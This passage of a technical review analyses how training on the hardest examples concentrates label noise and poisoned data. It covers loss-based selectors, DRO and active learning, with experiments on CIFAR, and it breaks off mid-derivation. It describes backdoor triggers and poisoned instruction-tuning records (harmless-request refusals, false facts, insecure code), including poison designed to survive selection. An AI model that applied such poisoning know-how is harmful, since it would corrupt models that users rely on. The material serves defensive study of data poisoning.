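# Difficulty-based data selection as an amplifier of label noise and data poisoning

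## Selecting training examples by difficulty

Difficulty-based data selection means training a machine-learning model mainly on the examples it handles worst. The developer gives each example in a pool of candidates a difficulty score, which measures how hard it is for a model, then devotes the training time, or the money for human labelling, to the examples with the highest scores. A selector is the rule for scoring and choosing examples, and its budget, *b*, is the fraction of the pool that it keeps. Developers use selectors because computation and human labels are expensive and large datasets contain a lot of repetition.

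Examples can be hard for different reasons. In *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) distinguish rare or intricate examples, which are more valuable than the average example, from corrupted or mislabelled ones, which are less valuable. A selector that cannot tell these apart may fill the training set with errors or with data planted to change the model's behaviour. Whether this happens depends on the difficulty score and the kind of bad data. Selecting hard examples usually increases the share of wrong labels but reduces the share of data planted to create ordinary backdoors, which are hidden behaviours the model learns from that data, unless the attacker knows the score and designs the planted data to suit it.

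### Loss, gradient norm and entropy

An image classifier sorts images into categories. For each image, it outputs one probability per category, and the probabilities add up to one. The loss on an example measures how badly this output fits the label. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the labelled category. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Language models use the same loss on each successive piece of text.

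Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the software computes the gradient, a vector with one entry per adjustable weight. Each entry gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The software then moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. An example's gradient norm is the length of its gradient, which measures how much that example alone would change the weights.

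Once a model classifies an example correctly and confidently, the example's loss and gradient are close to zero, so training on it again barely changes the weights. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) shows that removing one example from a training step changes the rate at which the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times the removed example's gradient norm. Examples with small gradients are therefore safe to leave out of that step. But a large gradient does not prove that an example is useful, because, as Paul and her colleagues note in a footnote, large gradients can cancel one another. The bound therefore does not justify keeping only the examples with the largest gradients.

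The highest-loss examples provide much of the training signal, at least on clean data. In *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories. A gradient computed from only the 10% of examples with the highest loss had the same sign as the full gradient in more than 80% of its entries.

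Loss can also stand in for gradient norm. Computing a gradient takes roughly twice as long as computing a loss, so a selector that needs only the loss avoids most of the computation on the examples it rejects. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) compares the two on 20,000 samples and finds that high gradient norm always came with high loss, but some samples in a language dataset had high loss and almost no gradient. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) instead uses an upper bound on the gradient norm that needs only the last layer of the network.

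Paul and her colleagues introduced a further approximation, EL2N (short for "error L2-norm"). It represents the label as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the labelled category and 0 elsewhere. EL2N is the Euclidean distance between this vector and the predicted probabilities, measured a few passes into training and averaged over several training runs (ten in their experiments).

Entropy measures how spread out the prediction is. For probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ it equals −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is zero when one category has all the probability and largest when every category has the same probability. Two similar measures are the margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and least confidence, which uses only the highest one. A small margin or a low top probability indicates a difficult example.

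### Where developers select by difficulty

During training, a selector can choose examples within each batch, the group of examples used for a single training step. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, which is to draw a large batch at random, score every example in it with the current model, and train on the top scorers. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) describes recent systems for pretraining language models that draw twice as many documents as they need and discard half. These systems score a document by how well its gradient aligns with that of a target dataset, which is not the same as difficulty. Scoring a document this way takes as much compute as training on it, and *DAiSy* cites earlier work in which the gains from selection largely disappeared once the compute used for scoring was counted.

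Dataset pruning happens once, before the main training run. Paul and her colleagues scored the examples in CIFAR-10 early in training, discarded the easiest half (those with the lowest EL2N scores), and trained new networks on the rest with no loss of accuracy. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) shows that keeping hard examples works better when data is abundant, but keeping easy ones works better when it is scarce.

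Active learning starts from a pool of unlabelled examples. The model scores the pool, a selector picks examples, a human annotator labels them, and the model trains on them. This repeats until the labelling budget runs out. Uncertainty sampling picks the examples with the least certain predictions, measured by entropy, margin or least confidence. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most widely adopted approach.

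Instruction tuning teaches a language model to follow requests by training it on pairs of instructions and answers. Developers gather these pairs from public datasets, synthetic generators and vendors, then fine-tune on a small top-scoring subset. Selection methods rank pairs by their estimated influence on a target task, by quality, or by difficulty, according to *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026). The main difficulty score is IFD (instruction-following difficulty), which compares the loss on an answer with and without its instruction.

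In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a problem several times, a checker marks each attempt, and training reinforces the attempts with better marks. Difficulty is measured by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, and developers usually discard problems at both ends of the range. *Act Wisely* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, explains that when all eight attempts at a problem succeed or all eight fail, no attempt has a better mark than the others, so the problem yields no useful gradient.

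The width of the band depends on preference and budget. *VeriGraph* (2026), on data-analysis agents, keeps pass rates from 0.1 to 0.8 over eight attempts, or one to six successes. *QUBRIC* (2026), on open-ended questions, keeps 20% to 50% and describes items with very low pass rates as disproportionately noisy. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) selects problems during training and mostly ends up with moderately difficult ones. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a small reasoning model, describes filtering again between training stages to remove problems that had become easy, so the minimum difficulty rose as the model improved.

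### Scores that use the label and scores that do not

Loss and EL2N compare the prediction with the label. Entropy, margin and least confidence depend only on the prediction, so active learning can use them on unlabeled examples. For most kinds of bad data, whether the selector uses the label matters more than any other detail of the selector.

Suppose a model classifies photographs as cat or dog, does it well, and gives a sharp photograph of a cat a 99% probability of being a cat. If somebody has labelled that photograph "dog", the loss is 4.6. The EL2N score, which is the length of the vector from the label to the prediction, is 1.40, just under its maximum of √2 (about 1.41). The entropy is close to zero because it depends only on the prediction, which is equally confident whichever label the photograph has. A dark, blurred photograph of a cat with the correct label, for which the model's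 output is 50/50, has an EL2N score of only 0.71, half the maximum, but the highest entropy possible with two categories.

| Photograph | Label | Probability of "cat" | Loss | EL2N | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cat | cat | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Sharp cat | dog | 0.99 | 4.61 | 1.40 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| Blurred cat | cat | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0 |

A selector that ranks by loss or EL2N picks the mislabelled cat first, while one that ranks by entropy or margin picks the blurred cat first and gives the mislabelled photograph the same low priority as a correctly labelled copy. This result depends on the model still giving the wrong label a low probability, and on wrong labels being spread evenly over sharp and blurred photographs. Large networks that train for long enough can memorise wrong labels, after which the loss on them falls. If annotators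 make most of their mistakes on blurred photographs, selecting by entropy will also favour mislabelled examples.

Gradient norm depends on the label once training has begun. Before the first step, the weights contain no information about labels, and Paul and her colleagues note that the averaged gradient norm should then, in theory, not depend on the labels. Like loss and EL2N, IFD and pass rate depend on the label, which is the recorded answer for IFD and the checker's answer key for pass rate. If the key is wrong, the checker rejects correct attempts and an easy problem looks hard.

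Dropping the label from the score may make selection less effective. Paul and her colleagues compared EL2N with three scores computed without labels by training on the top-scoring half of CIFAR-10, and only the scores that used labels clearly beat a random half. This is weaker evidence against entropy than it seems. One of the three label-free scores measured how far the prediction was from an even spread over the categories, so its top half contained the images with the most confident predictions, whereas uncertainty sampling selects the least confident. The other two summed gradients of the network's outputs and did not measure uncertainty directly.

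Reducible loss keeps the label and corrects for it. Mindermann and colleagues subtract from the current loss on an example the loss of a reference model trained on other data:

reducible loss = loss under the current model − loss under the reference model.

An example that the current model has already learned has a low first term. A cat mislabelled as "dog" has a high first term, but its second term is also high because nothing in the reference model's training would lead it to predict "dog", so the difference is small. The highest-scoring examples are those that a model can learn and this model has not learned yet. The correction works for errors that the reference model cannot predict. If a systematic error also appears in the reference model's training data, the reference model's loss on that error is low and the subtraction removes little. *BLADE* (2026), a selection method for language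 models, addresses a different weakness. A fixed reference model becomes less informative as the main model improves, so *BLADE* updates the reference periodically.

### Kinds of bad data

Label noise means wrong or ambiguous labels that nobody planted to do harm. Its simplest form is the random wrong label, which researchers simulate by replacing the labels of some examples with random ones. Hu and colleagues drew the replacements from all ten CIFAR-10 categories, including the correct one, so a dataset with "25% random labels" has about 22.5% wrong labels. An example is ambiguous when no single label is clearly right. Mindermann and colleagues give the case of images from the web, where the accompanying text rarely describes the picture accurately.

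Some inputs are unlearnable regardless of their label. Hu and colleagues made two kinds, one by shuffling an image's pixels and the other by replacing the image with random noise of the same average brightness and variance. Both keep the original label, but a person can no longer see anything in the picture that supports it.

Poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change what a model learns. Much of the research concerns backdoors, in which the unwanted behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. In a dirty-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to images of many kinds and labels them all as one target category. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker alters only images that truly belong to the target category, so every label is correct and an annotator finds nothing to correct. Zhi and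 colleagues used two clean-label methods, one that adds barely visible disturbances and one that adds a faint wave pattern across the whole image. The usual measure of either kind of backdoor is the attack success rate, the fraction of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants.

Poison can also work without a trigger. Ren and colleagues planted three kinds of instruction-tuning records: refusals of harmless requests, false statements of fact, and code with security flaws. A model that learns from these records behaves badly on ordinary requests.

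### Survival rate and enrichment factor

Studies of these problems are hard to compare because they report different measures, such as accuracy, error rates and counts of poisoned samples. Ren and colleagues use two quantities that need only a list of what the selector kept. The survival rate is the fraction of bad examples that the selector keeps, and the clean survival rate is the same fraction for clean examples. The enrichment factor, *E*, is the share of bad data after selection divided by the contamination rate, *r*, which is the share before selection. The selector amplifies the bad data if *E* is above 1 and dilutes them if it is below 1.

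In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 images, 500 are mislabelled, so *r* is 5%. A selector with a budget of 20% keeps 2,000 images. If 300 of these are mislabelled, the survival rate is 60% for mislabelled images and about 18% for clean ones. The mislabelled share rises from 5% to 15%, so *E* is 3. If the selector had kept only 40 mislabelled images, their share would have fallen to 2% and *E* would be 0.4. A random choice would keep about 100 and leave *E* at 1. The two survival rates and *r* determine *E*.

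From here on, this report compares results using survival rate and enrichment factor. Both also apply to selection within a batch, where *E* is the bad share of the examples used for training divided by the bad share of the pool. Zhi and colleagues report the survival rate of poisoned images as the "selection rate". Neither survival rate nor enrichment factor measures harm. An enrichment factor of 3 can raise the share of bad data from 0.1% to 0.3% or from 10% to 30%, and the resulting damage depends on the data and the model, so backdoor experiments also need the attack success rate.

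## What theory says about when selection concentrates bad data

A short counting argument links the enrichment factor to the survival rates. Let S_p be the survival rate of the bad examples and S_c the survival rate of the clean ones. From a pool of *N* examples, the selector keeps *rN*·S_p bad ones and (1 − *r*)*N*·S_c clean ones, and together these fill the *bN* available places. Dividing by *N* gives

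b = r·S_p + (1 − r)·S_c.

The bad share of the selected set is *r*·S_p/*b*, and dividing it by *r* gives the enrichment factor:

E = S_p / b.

Ren and colleagues prove this for poisoned instruction data, but their proof uses only counting, so it holds for any selector and any kind of bad data. For the same reason, it gives no prediction without a measured or estimated S_p. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that *E* is above 1 exactly when the selector keeps bad examples at a higher rate than clean ones.

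The identity also limits *E* to the smaller of 1/*b*, reached when every bad example is selected, and 1/*r*, reached when every selected example is bad. One selector that Ren and colleagues tested reached this limit. With a budget of 15%, it kept all 93 poisoned records in a pool of 1,488, which gives an *E* of 6.67.

Suppose that a pool has 10,000 examples, 10% of them bad, and the budget is 10%. If 70% of the bad examples survive, the selected set contains 700 of the 1,000 bad examples and only 300 of the 9,000 clean ones, or 3.3%. The selected set is then 70% bad, so *E* is 7. Selection has removed almost all of the clean data as well as concentrating the bad data. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows vary it.

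| *r* | *b* | S_p | S_c | Bad share after selection | *E* | Ceiling on *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 3.3% | 70% | 7 | 10 |
| 1% | 10% | 70% | 9.4% | 7% | 7 | 10 |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 44% | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| 40% | 10% | 25% | 0% | 100% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A selection budget of 50% limits *E* to 2, even when every bad example is selected. When a very large share of the pool is bad, an *E* of 2.5 can mean that the selected set contains no clean examples.

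When bad data is rare, *E* is close to the ratio S_p/S_c. This approximation fails when bad data takes up much of the budget. In the first row, the ratio is 21, three times the true *E*. At contamination rates of 9% to 10%, Ren and colleagues found that the ratio was off by a median of 22%.

The enrichment factor, *E*, is usually higher when bad data is rarer. High-scoring bad examples take up places in the selected set, so removing some of them lowers the cutoff and a larger fraction of the remaining bad examples passes it. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, cutting the contamination rate from 10% to 0.5% raised *E* from 7.0 to 12.8, although the bad share of the selected set still fell from about 70% to about 6%.

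### The upper tail of the scores

If a selector keeps the top scorers, S_p is the fraction of bad examples with scores above the cutoff. This fraction depends on the spread of the bad examples' scores as well as their mean. Suppose that clean and bad scores are both normally distributed, clean scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, bad examples are rare, and the budget is 10%, which puts the cutoff at 1.28. If bad scores have the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, 26% of them pass the cutoff, so *E* is 2.6. With a budget of 1%, *E* would be about 12. If bad scores instead have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the bad examples are harder than clean ones on average, but only about 0.5% of them pass the 10% cutoff, so *E* is 0.05.

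Ren and colleagues propose measuring the tail directly, as the fraction of poison that scores above the cutoff that would apply to the clean data alone. Across six combinations of selector and poison, this fraction was at least 60% in the three where selection amplified the poison and at most 0.8% in the three where selection diluted it. This clear split is unsurprising, because the fraction is nearly equal to S_p. The measure is useful in practice because a developer with a labelled sample of the poison in question can compute it before training.

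Examples with wrong labels easily end up among those with the highest loss. Suppose 500 of 10,000 images have wrong labels, and a classifier is right about 95% of the images and has not memorised the errors. It disagrees with nearly all of the 500 wrong labels and with 475 of the 9,500 correct ones. If a selector keeps these disagreements, which are roughly the highest-loss examples, about half the labels in the selected set are wrong, and *E* is about 10. Improving the classifier increases this concentration until it starts to memorise the errors. At 99% accuracy, it disagrees with only 95 correct labels, so the share of wrong labels rises to 84% and *E* to about 17.

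A larger budget usually lowers *E*, which must reach 1 when the selector keeps everything. Ren and colleagues prove that *E* never rises with the budget if the ratio of bad to clean examples increases steadily with the score, because the examples added by a lower cutoff are then cleaner than those already selected. This condition fails for the narrow group of bad examples with mean 0.5. Their *E* rises from 0.05 at a budget of 10% to about 1.9 at a budget of 50%, because the larger budget takes in almost the whole group. Selecting less strictly can therefore amplify moderately difficult bad data that a stricter selection would dilute.

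### Weighting examples by inverse probability

Drawing bad examples more often does not have to give them more influence on training. In importance sampling, the software draws example *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and multiplies its gradient *g*ᵢ by 1/(*Np*ᵢ), so an example with twice the chance of selection gets half the weight. The expected gradient is then

Σ pᵢ · gᵢ/(N pᵢ) = (1/N) Σ gᵢ,

which is the ordinary average over the pool. The probabilities also cancel in the part of the sum that comes from bad examples. Their expected contribution is the same as under uniform sampling, however high their difficulty scores.

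Suppose a pool of 100 examples has five mislabelled ones with gradient norm 4 and 95 clean ones with gradient norm 0.2, and the sampler draws examples in proportion to gradient norm. The mislabelled examples make up 51% of the draws, so *E* is about 10. With the weights, every draw produces a step of the same length, and mislabelled examples supply 51% of the total gradient length, the same as under uniform sampling. Without the weights, each mislabelled draw produces a step 20 times as long as a clean one, and the mislabelled share of the gradient length rises to about 95%.

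In this example, five wrong labels already supply half of the gradient length under uniform sampling, and importance sampling with the weights does not reduce that share. The equality also holds only on average, for one step from given model parameters, and only if every example with a non-zero gradient has some chance of selection. Top-*k* selection, which keeps the *k* highest scorers, gives the rejected examples no chance of selection, so no finite weight can correct for their absence. Other samplers favour difficult examples and could apply the weights, but leave them out. Both kinds of selector train the model to lower an average loss that favours difficult examples instead of the average loss over the pool.

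### Training on the worst-off fraction

Some methods change the objective in this way deliberately. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to do well on the worst of the data distributions near the training distribution. Its main purpose is to protect small groups, which have little effect on the average loss. In the version called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a nearby distribution may multiply the weight of any example by up to 1/α, where α is a fraction the developer chooses. The worst such distribution puts all its weight on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. CVaR training is therefore difficulty-based selection with loss as the score and α as the budget. If α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, the CVaR loss is at least as high as the average loss of any group, so a low CVaR loss guarantees a low average loss for every group.

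The limit on the weights also limits the share of training weight that bad data can receive. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses Huber's contamination model, in which a fraction 1 − ε of the training data comes from the clean distribution and a fraction ε from an arbitrary one. No example's weight can grow by more than a factor of 1/α, which is the same ceiling as 1/*b*. These outliers can therefore fill up to ε/α of the worst-off fraction α, or all of it if ε is at least α. Protecting a smaller group means choosing a smaller α, which raises the share of the training weight that outliers can receive. With 5% outliers, that share is up to a quarter when α is 20% and up to half when α is 10%.

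Zhai and colleagues tested whether outliers caused DRO's poor results by training models on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Both CVaR and a related DRO method gave lower and less stable accuracy than ordinary training. The researchers then removed the 200 highest-loss records, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 records. Both DRO methods trained stably and did well on the remaining data. This is not conclusive, because the procedure also removes correct records that are hard to predict, and removing those would help any method that concentrates on difficult records. In a more direct test, they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, which affected ordinary training slightly and the DRO methods severely.

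A softer form of DRO keeps every example and gives difficult ones more weight. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the weight grows exponentially with the loss. With the scale of the exponent set to 1, a mislabelled photograph whose label the model assigns a probability of 0.01 gets 99 times the weight of a correctly labelled one at 0.99. Kumar and colleagues therefore cap the weights. A cap at the weight for a loss of 2 would reduce that ratio to about 7. They designed the cap for accidental noise, not for malicious data. They also describe the opposite approach, min-min DRO, which trains on the most favourable nearby distribution and so gives high-loss examples less weight.

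At each training step, DORO sorts the batch by loss, drops the fraction ε with the highest loss, and applies DRO to the rest. In a batch of 1,000 with ε at 1% and α at 10%, it drops the ten hardest examples and trains on the next 99. This raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% on CelebA, a set of face photographs, from 63.9% to 68.0% on a set of online comments, and from 68.2% to 69.1% on COMPAS. On the last two datasets, plain CVaR had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, even though it is meant to improve that measure.

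These gains probably overstate DORO's advantage somewhat. Zhai and colleagues chose α and ε to maximize worst-group accuracy, and selected the final model using validation data with known group membership, which developers often lack. DORO also had one more setting to tune than plain DRO, which is DORO with ε set to zero.

Discarding by loss also removes correct examples that are hard. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data. If its members had the highest losses, an ε of 1% would discard the whole group that DRO was supposed to protect. Zhai and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose with ε up to 0.5% and then fell. They suggest that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise, but their only evidence is that this setting worked best.

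Kumar and colleagues object that DORO defends against too strong an adversary and wastes data. Zhai and colleagues had already argued that it discards no example permanently, because an example dropped at one step can return at the next. That is true of examples whose loss falls as the model learns from similar ones, but a rare example with nothing similar in the training set may stay among the hardest and never contribute.

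DORO's theoretical guarantee is weaker than it first appears. Suppose that the average squared loss on clean data is at most σ². Zhai and colleagues prove that a model minimising the DORO objective has a clean CVaR loss within

(2σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε))

of the best possible, provided that ε is at least the true contamination rate. Bounds on higher moments of the loss give a faster rate, and the paper also shows that no method can improve on these rates in general. But with only σ known, the CVaR loss can never exceed σ/√α, so the guarantee adds information only when ε is below roughly α/4. For α equal to CelebA's smallest group, that means contamination below about 0.2%.

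The theorem also concerns the exact minimiser, and Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that no one has shown that DORO's algorithm finds it, even approximately. They prove a guarantee for their own algorithm against a stronger attacker, who inspects the clean sample and replaces any fraction ε of it with arbitrary points. The error is at most a constant times √ε, where the constant depends on the spread of the inputs, the steepness of the loss and the size of the best model's weights.

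The method behind that result does not select difficult examples, so the result does not show that training on them is safe. Li and colleagues measure closeness between distributions by Wasserstein distance, which is how far the data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the models they cover, Wasserstein DRO amounts to minimising the average loss plus a penalty on large weights. Their algorithm computes averages from the data with a robust mean estimator, which tolerates a fraction ε of arbitrary points. They describe CVaR as the opposite of robust estimation, since it puts all its weight on the high-loss points that a robust method would downweight. The guarantee assumes a linear model, a convex loss of limited steepness and inputs with bounded covariance. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) had earlier allowed arbitrary corruption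 of a fraction ε, but its error bound for inputs with bounded covariance grows with √(*d*ε), where *d* is the number of dimensions.

### Querying near the decision boundary

Active learning selects inputs without using their labels, but it can still concentrate bad data if an attacker controls some of the inputs. *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) analyses this for linear separators, which assign one of two labels according to the sign of a weighted sum of the input's features. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which this sum is zero.

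The algorithm works in rounds. Each round obtains labels only for points in a narrow band around the current boundary, fits a new separator to them, and narrows the band. The separators still under consideration classify almost everything outside the band the same way, so labels there would add little. Inside the band, moderate accuracy is enough to cut the overall error by a constant factor. The number of labels needed therefore grows only with a power of the logarithm of 1/*e*, where *e* is the target error rate.

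An attacker can also exploit the narrow band. In the malicious-noise model, a fraction *r* of the pool consists of arbitrary inputs with arbitrary labels, chosen by an adversary who knows the state of the algorithm. The adversary can put all of them inside the band. If the band holds a fraction *b* of the clean data, the bad share inside it can reach roughly *r*/*b*. With 0.1% of the pool corrupted and a band that holds 1% of the clean data, about 9% of the examples in the band are bad. The last band holds a share of the data proportional to *e*, so corruption that is negligible in the whole pool can dominate the final rounds. Purely random label errors do not have this effect because the band depends only on the inputs, which makes *E* equal to 1.

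Even a few malicious inputs can have a large effect. The adversary can place a mislabelled point close to the boundary but very far from the origin. A small rotation of the separator then greatly changes that point's weighted sum, and its loss can outweigh the losses of all the clean points. Awasthi and colleagues therefore add an outlier-removal step before asking for labels. The algorithm gives each input in the band a weight between 0 and 1, keeping the total close to the number of inputs. The weights must also keep the weighted average of the squared sums small for every separator near the current one. Clean inputs in the band already meet this requirement, so the step mostly reduces the weight of extreme points. Malicious inputs that look ordinary stay in, but each can do only limited damage.

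With this step, the algorithm reaches error *e* in polynomial time if *r* is below a fixed constant times *e*. That is close to the best possible, because no algorithm can tolerate a rate above *e*/(1 + *e*). If the adversary can change labels but not inputs, the algorithm tolerates the same rate without outlier removal.

The proof assumes that the true boundary is linear and passes through the origin, and that the clean inputs follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, a family that includes the standard normal distribution. Deep networks trained on photographs or text do not meet these conditions. An attacker can still crowd the region where such a network is uncertain, because that part of the argument relies only on counting, but the proof does not show that removing outliers would limit the damage for these networks.

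## Experiments with planted label errors and corrupted inputs

Researchers can measure a survival rate only if they know which examples are bad. The simplest way to know is to damage a random part of a well-curated dataset. Three groups did this in 2021 and 2022, and later researchers repeated some of their experiments and corrected one of their claims. In most of these experiments, selectors that ranked examples by loss or a similar score filled the training set with planted errors. Accuracy often fell far below what random selection gives.

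### Selective Backprop on corrupted images

Hu and colleagues tested Selective Backprop, the method that Jiang and colleagues introduced in their 2019 paper on the "biggest losers". The software keeps a record of recent losses. It runs each new image through the network to get its loss, then looks up the fraction of recorded losses that are no higher. This fraction is the value of the cumulative distribution function, or CDF. The chance of selecting the image is

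P = CDF(loss)^β,

where β is zero or more and sets how strict the selection is. Selected images wait in a buffer until there are enough for a training step, and they receive no importance weights. Because CDF values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of selection, which is the budget *b*, is 1/(β + 1). Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, 1 keeps half of the images, and 2 keeps a third. With β at 2, an image with the median loss has a 25% chance of selection and the hardest image is almost certain to be chosen.

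The formula limits how far Selective Backprop can concentrate bad data. In the worst case, when every bad example has a higher loss than every clean one, the clean share of the selected set is (1 − *r*)^(β + 1). With 50% random labels, about 45% of the labels are wrong. Mislabeled images can then make up at most 70% of the selected set when the method keeps half of the images, and 83% when it keeps a third.

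Hu and colleagues corrupted 25% or 50% of the CIFAR-10 training images by randomizing their labels, shuffling their pixels, or replacing them with Gaussian noise. They left the test images intact and trained a large convolutional network for 100 passes over the data. The table gives the lowest test error, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Clean data | Random labels, 25% / 50% | Shuffled pixels, 25% / 50% | Gaussian noise, 25% / 50% |
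|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.28% | 8.53% / 13.27% | 4.98% / 6.88% | 5.27% / 6.72% |
| Selective Backprop, keeping 50% | 4.26% | 9.03% / 14.66% | 5.48% / 7.71% | 5.68% / 8.47% |
| Selective Backprop, keeping 33% | 4.39% | 12.28% / 33.73% | 6.31% / 9.95% | 7.18% / 17.92% |
| Sampling in proportion to loss, 33% setting | 4.81% | 8.65% / 13.20% | 5.71% / 6.95% | 5.35% / 6.89% |

On clean data, keeping a third of the images barely reduced accuracy and made training three times faster. With 50% random labels, keeping a third led to an error of 33.73%, compared with 13.27% for ordinary training. Keeping half of the images did much less damage. With a quarter of the labels randomised, it doubled the training speed and added only half a percentage point of error.

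"Speed" here is measured by the number of images used for gradient updates before the error came within a factor of 1.2 of the best error from ordinary training. Runs that kept a third of the images never reached that target on any corrupted dataset. The measure excludes the time spent scoring images, so if scoring an image takes a third as long as training on it, the threefold gain on clean data shrinks to about 1.5-fold.

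Hu and colleagues also tracked the corrupted share of the training batches when 25% of the images were corrupted. For all three kinds of corruption, both Selective Backprop and a second method, which samples images in proportion to their loss, had a higher share than ordinary training. The second method lost little accuracy on most of the corrupted datasets, but its speed gain fell from 1.7 times on clean data to between 1.0 and 1.1. It switches selection on only when it estimates that this will make the gradient less variable. Hu and colleagues believe that it switched selection off for most steps on corrupted data, so it would have been mostly ordinary training.

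Hu and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every shuffled image in the same way, which preserved the information in the picture. A convolutional network has trouble using that information because it relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels. The shuffled images were therefore very hard to learn and of little use for classifying ordinary photographs. This is a different problem from having a wrong label.

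### Ranking by entropy instead of loss

Hu and colleagues then replaced the loss in the formula with the prediction's entropy. With 50% random labels, this version reached the target error twice as fast as ordinary training. Because entropy doesn't depend on the label, examples with randomly planted errors get no higher priority than correctly labeled ones, and *E* is about 1.

With 50% Gaussian noise images, entropy did slightly worse than loss, probably because a noise image gives the network no evidence for any category. If the network spreads its prediction evenly over the ten categories, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum. The loss on such an image is also 2.30, whatever its label, but a clean photograph whose correct category gets a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Ranking by loss therefore puts some clean photographs above the noise images, whereas no photograph can have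 a higher entropy than a noise image.

Not all measures of uncertainty amplify noise. Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021) tested BALD, an active-learning score that is high when plausible versions of the model make confident but conflicting predictions. In their workshop paper, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning*, they added noise images to a set of handwritten digits until noise made up about 20% of the data. After a warm-up period, about 20% of the images selected with BALD were noise, the same as under random selection. This is probably because the versions of the model were all unsure about the noise images, so they did not make confident predictions that conflicted.

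### Training on the hardest tenth of each batch

The same workshop paper tested selection by loss with 10% of the labels randomly changed. On two sets of small photographs and one of handwritten digits, the highest-loss images were "overwhelmingly" mislabelled. If more than half of the selected labels were wrong, *E* was above 5.

The full paper, *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022), compares more selectors on more data. For CIFAR-10, the researchers scored 320 images at a time and trained the model on the 32 with the highest scores. They used half of the training set for this and kept the other half for the reference model that reducible loss requires. They ran the same comparison on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and on CINIC-10, which has ten categories and several times as many images as CIFAR-10. The table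 gives final test accuracy, first with clean labels and then with 10% label noise. Clothing-1M has no planted errors.

| Selection rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | Clothing-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 87% / 85% | 54% / 50% | 80% / 78% | 70% |
| Highest loss | 90% / 28% | 42% / 4% | 36% / 16% | 65% |
| Highest gradient norm | 61% / 23% | 42% / 4% | 50% / 16% | 64% |
| Gradient norm with importance weights | 89% / 84% | 55% / 48% | 82% / 79% | 70% |
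| Highest entropy, chosen before training | 55% / 48% | 18% / 14% | 39% / 39% | 55% |
| Lowest reference-model loss | 60% / 62% | 43% / 43% | 60% / 64% | 48% |
| Highest reducible loss | 91% / 91% | 61% / 60% | 83% / 82% | 72% |

On clean CIFAR-10, training on the examples with the highest loss worked better than uniform sampling. With 10% of labels corrupted, the accuracy of high-loss selection fell from 90% to 28%, while uniform sampling lost only two percentage points. Sampling by gradient norm did equally badly without importance weights. With the weights, it stayed close to uniform sampling, as expected when they cancel the effect of drawing mislabelled images more often.

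Some of the failures in the table have causes other than planted errors. Without planted errors, selection by loss still reached only 36% on CINIC-10, compared with 80% for uniform sampling. Selection by entropy did poorly everywhere, but label noise made it only slightly worse, which is consistent with entropy not depending on the label. Choosing the images with the lowest loss under the reference model avoids most wrong labels, but it also did worse than uniform sampling because it selects easy images that the main model has already learned.

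Clothing-1M contains over a million clothing pictures from the web, in 14 categories, and many of the labels are wrong. Uniform sampling took 30 passes over the data to reach 69% accuracy, while selection by reducible loss took two. Selection by loss or by unweighted gradient norm never reached that accuracy. Across several network designs, selection by reducible loss needed on average 18 times fewer training steps than uniform sampling. It reduced total computation by a factor of only 2.7, because scoring examples and training the reference model also take computation. These results are consistent with selection by loss choosing mislabeled pictures, but the experiment did not identify which labels were wrong, so it could not measure this.

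### How reducible loss is derived

Reducible loss comes from asking which example would most improve predictions on data outside the training set. Suppose the model has already trained on data *D*, and *H* is a holdout set with inputs *x*_H and labels *y*_H. The best next example (*x*, *y*) is the one that makes the holdout labels most probable after training on it, so it has the largest value of

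log p(y_H | x_H, D, x, y).

Training on every candidate to find this value would cost far too much. Bayes' rule exchanges the positions of the candidate's label and the holdout labels:

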